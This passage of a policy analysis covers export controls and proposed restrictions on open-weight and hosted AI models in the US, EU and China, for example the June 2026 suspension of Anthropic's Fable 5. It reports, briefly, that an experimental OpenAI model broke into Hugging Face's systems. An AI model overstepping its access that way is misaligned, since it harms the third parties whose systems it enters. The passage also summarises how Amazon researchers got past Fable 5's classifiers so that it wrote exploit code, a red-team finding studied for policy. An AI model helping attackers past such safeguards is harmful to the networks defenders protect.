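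If the rival state holds back its own developer's model for K months, the delay becomes min(C, L + K). If a developer in a third country is T months behind the first company, the delay becomes min(C, L + K, T). The table assumes that the first state's cap lasts 24 months, the rival's lasts 12, and the third-country developer is 15 months behind.

| Rival's lag (L) | Only the first state caps | Both states cap | Both cap, but a third country doesn't |
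|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 months | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 7 months | 7 | 19 | 15 |
| 10 months | 10 | 22 | 15 |
| 13 months | 13 | 24 | 15 |

The four- and seven-month rows use AISI's estimate from July 2026, and the ten-month row uses the top of its range for 2025. The thirteen-month row adds six months to the seven-month figure, assuming every Chinese model came out six months late while American companies kept their pace.

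With a four-month lag, a cap in both states produces four times the delay of a cap in one. Each government therefore has much more reason to impose a cap if it expects the other to do the same. The last column shows why two states might not be enough. Once both have capped, a shorter lag between them hardly matters, and the delay depends mainly on the best developer outside the agreement.

The calculation overstates the effect of an American cap. AISI measured how far open models trail the best *closed* models, so the four to seven months apply only if an American company would otherwise have published its best model on the day it launched, which few would do. If a company meant to publish five months after its closed launch, and the Chinese equivalent came seven months after that launch, a cap would delay public access by two months. If the company's open model was no better than Kimi K3,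 a cap would cause no delay. China's position is different because its developers publish the strongest open models. A Chinese cap would keep these from the public until someone elsewhere published an equal, which an American company with a better closed model could do at any time.

The value of a delay also depends on when it happens. During the four months before April 2026, a cap would have kept a modest improvement from attackers. A four-month delay starting with the release of Mythos would have given defenders time to find and repair flaws with Mythos before attackers could run an equivalent without safeguards.

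### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, three days before Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights, a group of American technology companies published a letter on open models. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that the letter came amid speculation that the Trump administration might restrict such models, both for security reasons and to slow the spread of Chinese ones. The signers wanted the United States to build a "strong, open ecosystem" of its own and warned against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

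The letter repeats the argument software companies made about encryption, and like those companies, its signers have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models, and Meta has published several such models. Their argument is strong against a cap on American developers, because a user who can't get an American open model can download a Chinese one the same day. It is weaker against a ban on Chinese models, which would target the foreign supply itself, though such a ban could not recall existing copies.

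Hedlin also makes a diplomatic argument. If the United States proposed safety standards for open models without having strong ones of its own, Chinese officials could dismiss the proposal as an attempt to cripple their industry. If both countries published strong open models, each would give up something comparable by accepting the standards. He therefore wants the American government to commit tens of billions of dollars to buying safe open models from American developers, and leading companies to sell those developers the right to distil closed models. Under the export regulations, a president who overrides a finding of foreign availability is also expected to negotiate, and a president with more to offer would probably get further. But the plan would first increase the supply of powerful open models, and the negotiations might fail.

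### Two replies

Supporters of a cap can answer that the substitutes rivals offer are weaker. Kimi K3 wrote none of the exploits that give an attacker full control, while the best closed models wrote about 20. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the strongest closed systems can repair their networks. Nobody has published weights at that level, so this protection currently depends on the companies' own commercial choices. A cap would burden them little while they keep their best models closed, and it would be useful only if one of them decided to publish.

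Keeping a model closed protects better against criminals, who mostly use what is cheap and publicly available, than against a foreign intelligence service, which may be able to steal the model or get it through front companies.

The other reply is that foreign developers may stop publishing too. Observers have predicted since early 2025 that Beijing would force its companies to close their models, but Webster points out that the companies kept releasing open ones. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also asked for security and control, and Webster concluded in August that China had not yet decided how to balance them. In October, Chinese ministries proposed licensing exports of the largest models. If they adopt that rule and apply it to open releases, American companies will find it harder to argue that a cap at home achieves nothing.

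Even if China imposed a cap, it would cover only future models. Kimi K3's weights are already public under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so a later cap in either country could only keep the public from getting models better than Kimi K3.

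## The United States and Europe in 2026

American officials could not stop Moonshot AI from publishing Kimi K3, but they do have power over companies that run their models on American computers. In June 2026 they used that power on Anthropic and then on OpenAI. Neither company was trying to publish weights, but their cases matter for open models because they were the first in which the US government held back an American AI model, and lawmakers have since been drafting rules for future cases.

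### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Fable 5's main safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still get nothing dangerous. The US government helped test these safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

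Amazon researchers then found a way past the classifiers. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or giving any foreign person access. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) adds that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in that time, and couldn't have done so reliably even with more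 time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick had used an *is-informed letter*, a private notice from BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, telling one company that it needs a licence where the published rules don't require one. BIS can send these letters quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that they don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global (2026)).

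### The reasons officials gave

In the letter, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but he gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), posted that evening, reports that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration later complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously when Amazon raised them with the company. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

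Anthropic repeated Amazon's tests on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the order failed the test of foreign availability, because a Chinese model could already do what had alarmed officials.

Outsiders with less at stake than Anthropic agreed with that finding. Katie Moussouris, who specializes in reporting software flaws, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

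The government's best argument is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so anyone who bypassed every safeguard would have had the strongest hacking tool then available. Amazon's method did not bypass every safeguard, and Anthropic said that no tester had found one that did. Officials could reasonably have taken a small failure as a warning of a larger one. But Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find some bypasses, and no company can promise that there will be none. If officials applied the same standard to every developer, few new models would reach the public.

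Politics may also explain the order. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. Nothing published proves that this dispute influenced the order, but it is hard to rule out because officials released neither their evaluation nor the standard they applied.

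### The terms on which officials lifted it

Lutnick loosened the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. The models had been offline for 18 days, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

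In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company did not keep these commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more of the routine coding and debugging requests and sent them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

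The bargain resembles that of 1996, when officials let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop key recovery. The 1996 terms were in a published rule that applied to every exporter, whereas Anthropic's were in a letter to one company, and rivals could not tell from the news which safeguards would have satisfied the department. On 18 June, the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office had already said the action appeared to be a significant new use of export powers.

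By September Lutnick was satisfied. "They've done what we asked," he told an interviewer, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

### Is using a hosted model an export?

US export rules cover sending a controlled item abroad and releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which is called a *deemed export*. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the question goes to the computers that run the model and an answer comes back. The weights do not move, so it is unclear what Anthropic has exported.

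*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that ordinary use of Fable is probably not a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, although a skilled programmer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

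The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds two points. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code, and companies have relied on them since. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to let BIS regulate remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The second point is weaker, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt about an existing power.

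Supporters of the order have to identify something that reaches the foreign user. There are three candidates.

| What the user receives | Why it might be an export | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The use of the model | Export law has long covered intangible technology, and a user can put the model to work much as its owner can | BIS has treated remote use as a service |
| The model's abilities, through distillation | Companies do train rival models on the answers of stronger ones | Most customers never try it |
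| Each answer | The text plainly reaches the user, and some answers could help to make a controlled item | Lutnick restricted the models, not a type of answer |

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless makes the case for the first reading, describing an advanced model as exactly the kind of dual-use capability that export controls exist to govern. That fairly describes the law's purpose, but it doesn't make a customer's question count as a release.

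Chinese companies have distilled American models on a large scale, so distillation is a stronger argument for restricting access than the Harvard Law Review essay suggests. The essay compares it to working back from object code, which is slow and difficult. Distillation would justify limits on customers who send huge numbers of questions, or on particular Chinese companies, but it is a poor reason to cut off ordinary users such as Canadian office workers.

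The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested the theory about answers. It suits hacking especially well because the rules already control technical information for developing intrusion software. An exploit that a model wrote for a foreign customer might therefore need a licence, while a recipe or a translation would not. Such a rule would be narrow enough to defend, but a company would have to judge whether each answer needed a licence.

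The order had a much stronger legal basis where it covered employees. Foreign engineers at Anthropic who handle the weights receive the technology itself, so requiring a licence for them fits the usual meaning of a deemed export. The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published software. That seems doubtful, since the company had published only a service and kept the weights secret.

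Lutnick cited a rule on military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but required a licence for every foreigner. He also cited a 2018 power to set interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that his department had never used it.

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left the company with little to sue over. The next developer to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty about the department's authority.

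The department's November rule on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips was more conventional because it covered a physical export, the supply of the chips to a foreign data centre.

### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for approved organisations, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that the model would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company added that this process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else.

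The accounts differ on how much control officials had. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about the partners' participation, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved about 20 companies. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The same source said the administration asked for limits because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). In OpenAI's tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own.

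After more testing by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. According to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration had given the release a green light. A White House official rejected this description: "No such permission is required or granted." But a week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

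The official relied on Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review scheme, reading it as barring mandatory licences. But the order only bars reading the relevant section as *authorising* a licensing requirement for developing, publishing or releasing AI models, and another section preserves any power that agencies already have by law (White House). Lutnick's powers came from export law, so the order did not prevent him from using them.

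Kessler was more candid about how the two are related. He told the House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that avoid the voluntary route, and that developers now understand this.

The scheme gives companies little idea of when officials might ask them to hold a model back. The NSA's director decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of hacking ability.

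### American policy on open weights

Officials have been far more relaxed about open models. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report President Biden had requested. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever doing so. It advised the government to collect evidence about risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. It also recommended assessing *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond that of closed models and other existing tools.

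The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for the government to encourage open models, partly because they could become the global standard in business and research, and called the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer". It proposed helping start-ups and universities get computing power and having CAISI evaluate Chinese models. It did not adopt NTIA's idea of thresholds for restricting open weights. The executive order of June 2026 likewise explicitly creates no licence requirement for publication.

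Officials have also held back from punishing the makers of Chinese open models. Zhou's newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that none was on the department's trade blacklist over distillation by mid-October. American companies were making their models harder to distil, while policymakers worked on government procurement bans and support for American alternatives. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

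### Bills that could stop a release

Other proposals in Congress would let the government stop a model, though they seem designed for hosted models. In July, after an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, House members introduced a "kill switch" bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A shutdown power is useful against a model that runs on its developer's computers, but with open weights the government would have to use it before publication or apply it to the companies that run the model for others.

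The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a broader bill with his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to a Reuters report based on anonymous sources and summarised in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. Officials could block the release of a model they judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

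If the final text defines advanced models by ability, it will cover an American developer's open release as well as a hosted one, and would in effect be a release cap. Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models, so the cap would not restrict open developers until their models were as capable.

Anthropic has drafted its own AI safety bill, which it circulated in confidence until Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, an October 2026 report in The Next Web. Anthropic promised to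 rewrite the wording on state laws, which it conceded was too imprecise.

The Senate draft lets the government block a release and leaves the company to sue, while Anthropic's requires the government to sue. The Supreme Court required the same of film censors in 1965, so Anthropic's draft would be easier to defend if judges decided that weights are speech. But it would work badly for open weights unless developers had to give advance notice. Officials who learned of a release on the day would have to prove an imminent catastrophe while people were already downloading the file. Imminence would also be hard to prove because the danger from published weights may come months later, when someone removes the safeguards.

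*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), from the conservative Manhattan Institute, proposes a trade instead of a restriction. Leading companies want protection from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. Companies that claimed the protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Users choose Chinese models largely on price, but also because American open releases are irregular and hard to plan around.

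This would impose a safety test on open releases without banning them, since a company could decline the whole arrangement. Its weakness is that a company that would rather not publish its model has little reason to make it pass, and the same companies keep even their older models closed, partly for fear of distillation. The evaluators would need to distinguish a model that is too dangerous to release from one whose developer has not tried very hard to make it safe.

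### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by the news site Transformer, says strong AI legislation is now much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

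For hosted models, the main change may be scrutiny of how officials make policy. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to single companies. He is now in line to chair the committee. Some Republicans on the committee were also uneasy, and one asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

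The effect on open weights is harder to predict, because support for them does not follow party lines neatly. Stricter safety laws could cover open-weight models, but many lawmakers also want cheap alternatives to the largest companies. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to these models, saying they lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

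### Why officials acted only on hosted models

It seems odd that the government restricted customers who could only send questions to Fable 5, while its rules let any developer release a whole model publicly. A foreign military would gain far more from having a whole model than from sending questions to one.

Part of the explanation is legal. BIS can send an is-informed letter only about items that its regulations cover, and the regulations exclude published software and technology. Officials could argue that the regulations cover weights until they are published. But BIS would probably have to narrow the exclusion first, as it did for encryption software and gun files, and risk a free-speech challenge.

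Anthropic could turn its models off within hours and on again 18 days later, so officials who acted on thin evidence could mostly undo the damage they did. No order can withdraw published weights in the same way. This explains why the government has not acted on models already released, but not why it has no rule about future ones, since officials can delay a planned release and later allow it.

Open models also have political support in the United States. The administration sees them as a way to compete with China, and chip makers and software companies lobby for them.

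The main reason American officials have not restricted open models is probably that no American company has tried to release one with the abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6, and that the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which Lutnick cannot restrain with a letter. Officials have never had to choose between their support for open weights and their fear of hacking, so their inaction is weak evidence that they would tolerate an open release at that level.

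### Europe's compute threshold

The European Union (EU) has set rules in advance, while the United States has been deciding case by case. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on companies that supply *general-purpose* models (those that can do a wide range of tasks), wherever the companies are based. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, and so to pose a *systemic risk*. A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, rights or society across the EU.

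The line is ten times lower than the 10^26 in China's draft export rules. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them busy 40% of the time on average. It would reach the threshold after

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days.

A model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue otherwise, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or number of users. It can change the threshold without a new law, which should help keep it from becoming outdated, as encryption key length did as a measure, if officials use the power in time.

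Smaller open models face lighter rules. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require separate permission once a product has a certain number of users. Several well-known "open" models have had terms like these.

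| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Write technical documentation for officials and for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Test the model, including by simulated attack, and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
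| Report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | Yes |

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. It exists because a developer that publishes its model's weights and architecture has already given other companies much of what the documentation would tell them. Publication does not make a dangerous model safer and may make it more dangerous, so the developer must still meet the duties that concern danger.

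One of those duties, protecting a model's weights from theft, fits open models badly because their developers have already given the weights to everyone. The code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025 partly addresses this by exempting a model from the security measures if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. As with the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for weaker closed models, foreign developers who publish strong models therefore loosen the rules for developers of weaker ones.

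### Withdrawal and recall under Article 93

Above the threshold, the Act doesn't ban open release or require permission for it. It gives the Commission a power to intervene, which works roughly as follows:

1. A developer tells the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold, or will cross it. A company that plans a large training run should therefore report it well before release.
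2. The Commission can demand documents. If these are not enough, or if independent scientists alert it to a danger, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so.
3. It may open a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the case.
4. Under Article 93, it can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious and substantiated systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
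5. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can contest the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

This is formally a request under the Act, but the fine makes it closer to an order. The Act also provides much of what Anthropic found missing in June: a law passed in advance, a stated threshold and a chance to respond. But each step could take weeks, while the Commerce Department needed only one letter and 90 minutes.

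If the Commission acts slowly, its power could be useless against open weights. The Act's preamble says early notice is especially valuable for models that a developer plans to publish, because the rules may be harder to enforce after release. But the developer does not have to wait for an answer before publishing. If it went ahead, the Commission could have the files taken off European sites and could stop companies from selling the model as a service in the EU, at least where it could reach the supplier. The Act defines the recall of an AI *system* as getting it back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it, but nobody can do any of these to weights that strangers have already downloaded.

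Article 93 would also constrain European developers more than foreign ones. Mistral AI, the French company that released Mixtral over BitTorrent, has its headquarters, staff and many customers under European jurisdiction. A request to Mistral would be a domestic restraint, and the company would have strong reasons to obey. Moonshot AI could comply by withdrawing from the EU, and Europeans could still download its weights from a Chinese site.

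The Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment did not delay the Commission's power over general-purpose models.

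The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 in the article's first four months. European politicians have been at least as worried about losing access to American models. When Anthropic's models became unavailable in June, some members of the European Parliament called Washington's power over them a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed AI of its own. Open-weight models are one of the cheapest ways to get it, which gives the Commission a reason to be slow to withdraw them.

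## China's export catalogue and open models

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so Europeans who want AI that Washington can't switch off depend on Beijing for their supply. Chinese officials can stop companies in China from publishing weights, as Webster points out, but so far they have let the releases continue. In October 2026 they proposed adding the largest models to an export list that dates from 2001, and told developers to register certain exports in the meantime.

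### How the catalogue works

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export covers know-how, such as designs, manufacturing processes and code. China has two other main lists of controlled exports, both for dual-use items, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates the catalogue into English. One part of the catalogue lists technologies that nobody may export, and a much longer part lists those that companies may export only with permission.

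CSET's translation of the 2025 edition explains the code given to each entry. The first two digits give the year, the next two the industry, and the next two a serial number. The final letter is J for a banned technology or X for a restricted one. The draft entry for the largest AI models, 266504X, is therefore a 2026 entry for a restricted technology, with serial number 04 in the software industry.

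The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology write the catalogue together under the Foreign Trade Law. Separate regulations on technology trade set out how a company gets a licence for a restricted technology:

1. The company applies to the commerce department of its province.
2. Commerce officials review the trade side of the application and science officials review the technology. They have 30 working days.
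3. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent. Until the company has this letter, it may not hold substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer or make binding promises.
4. The company signs a contract and submits it. Officials then have 15 working days to issue the licence, and the contract takes effect only when they do.

This procedure assumes a buyer, a contract and a price. A developer who posts weights on a public website has none of these, so officials had to find another way to handle open releases.

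The ministries also remove entries from the catalogue. In July 2025 they dropped traditional Chinese architectural techniques and added some methods of making battery materials and extracting lithium and gallium, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

### TikTok's algorithm

The ministries first used the catalogue to restrain a Chinese software company in 2020. That August President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Beijing owner of the video app TikTok, to sell its American business, and several American companies were negotiating to buy it. On 28 August the ministries revised the catalogue for the first time in 12 years, adding personalised recommendation services based on data analysis to the restricted part. They did not name ByteDance, but the entry described the algorithm that chooses each TikTok user's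 next video.

ByteDance's engineers in China supplied that algorithm to the company's businesses abroad. According to BestHub's *Will TikTok's Core Algorithm Face Export Bans?*, a summary of Chinese commentary, a sale would probably have meant sending code, or the right to use it, abroad, which counted as an export. Experts advised the company to consider pausing the negotiations until it had completed the formalities. ByteDance replied that it would strictly comply with the law.

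The 2020 sale of TikTok never went through, mainly because American courts blocked Trump's orders against the app. When Congress passed a law in 2024 to force a sale, the algorithm was still in China's export catalogue. In the deal that closed in January 2026, ByteDance gave up control of the American business to a joint venture but kept the algorithm and licensed it. ByteDance had its own reasons for keeping its most valuable technology, so the catalogue was not the only cause. But the catalogue gave Beijing an effective veto over the sale, and officials never had to refuse a licence in public.

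### Meta's purchase of Manus

Chinese officials used a different power against Manus, whose software carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Its founders developed the software in China and moved the company to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy Manus for a reported $2 billion or more. In January 2026, the Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the deal complied with China's rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In April, the state planning agency used the rules for reviewing foreign investment to order the companies to unwind the deal.

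Officials therefore did not need a catalogue entry to stop the sale. With the order, Beijing warned other founders that it may still treat a company's technology as Chinese after the company moves its headquarters abroad. The order came after Meta had completed the purchase, when engineers and code may already have moved to Meta. If companies had to register beforehand, officials would learn of the next such deal earlier.

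### From private talks to a public draft

By June 2026, Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes talks led by the Ministry of Commerce with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the Chinese name of Z.ai). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Officials were also discussing training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

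*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes how officials in Beijing were also concerned about the hacking ability of foreign models such as Anthropic's Mythos. This concern prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. A Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos would be valuable to the state but dangerous to publish.

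On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) issued Announcement No. 48 jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology. It contains a draft and an order, which are easy to confuse:

- **The draft** would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The public could comment until 15 November. The licence requirements and bans have no force until the ministries adopt a final version.
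- **The order** took effect on the day of publication. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register on the ministry's website.

An exporter must register when it transfers ownership of a listed technology to a foreigner, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under a foreign owner or controller, as Manus did. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The duty also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They give the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value on the registration form.

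Officials can use registration to start collecting information even though they may still change the list's wording, so companies gain nothing by waiting for the final text.

### Three tests for a large model

The thresholds are in an annex to the announcement, which Token Runner went through item by item. A large model would need an export licence if it met any one of three tests:

- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 FLOP;
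- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are the weights;
- it ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

China's compute limit is ten times Europe's, so a company with 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach it, compared with about 29 days for the European threshold.

The size test is easier to check, because anyone can count the weights in a published file. But size and compute can diverge widely. Many of the largest open models are *mixtures of experts*, which hold many groups of weights and use only a few of them for any one word. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight in use and each *token*, a word or piece of a word in the training text. If a model has 2 trillion weights, uses 100 billion at a time and learns from 50 trillion tokens, its training takes about

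6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is less than a third of the compute limit. Such a model would need a licence because of its size alone. A smaller model that used all its weights for every token could pass the compute limit first.

The ranking test catches models that fall below both the compute and size thresholds, including those made by distillation. It also adjusts as the world's best models improve, which avoids the main weakness of compute limits: they go out of date as training becomes more efficient. However, a developer can calculate compute and size before training begins but can't know how its model will rank months later, since that depends on what rivals have released by then. The result could also depend on how officials count models. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have several versions near the top of a table, they could fill all ten places and leave out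 even the best Chinese model.

Ranking is a strange measure of danger, because a model doesn't become safer when a competitor pushes it from tenth place to eleventh. But China does lose less by releasing it, which suggests that the ministries wrote this test mainly to protect the country's lead in open models and to limit what rivals gain.

### Rules based on data, agents and malicious code

Other entries apply to models of any size. Chinese law has a category called *core data*, which affects national security, key parts of the economy or other vital public interests, and a broader, lower-tier category called *important data*. The draft would ban the export of large models that are trained on core data and offered as a service. Even small models trained on important data would need a licence, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

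This makes sense for open weights, because a model can memorise parts of its training text and people can extract them. Once the weights are public, nobody can delete any memorised secrets from every copy. But only the developer knows what text it trained the model on, so officials would have to rely on its records.

The draft treats *agents*, AI systems that plan and act by themselves, in a similar way. An agent would need a licence if it reached the performance level in the annex, which is the ability to break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools. Agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work would be banned from export. The licensing figures depend on an agent's settings as much as its ability, so a company could sell an agent with 199 tools and let the customer add more. American exporters could similarly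 avoid the 2020 control on map software by leaving out one function.

The ministry explained the hacking entries in a Q&A that the state news agency Xinhua published the same day. The draft would ban exports of technology in which AI writes malicious code and keeps rewriting it, for example to stop security programs recognising it. The ministry argued that attackers could use this technology against critical infrastructure, military industry or government systems, and that it might reach terrorists or other groups outside any state's control. The draft would require only a licence to export AI that helps find software flaws, which defenders need as much as attackers do. China has forbidden people to publish tools made for attacking networks since 2021, so the ban extends a policy that Chinese security researchers already know.

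General-purpose models make this distinction hard to apply. A model that can repair software can usually also write harmful code, and Kimi K3 tried to write exploits when British and American officials tested it. A ban on every model with that ability would cover most strong open models. The ministries probably mean only tools built to write harmful code, since they also promise easy licences for publishing models among the world's best, and a broader ban would block those models. But someone abroad could use a strong open model to build such a tool, so the narrower ban would leave much of the danger in place.

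### Publishing, installing and renting a model

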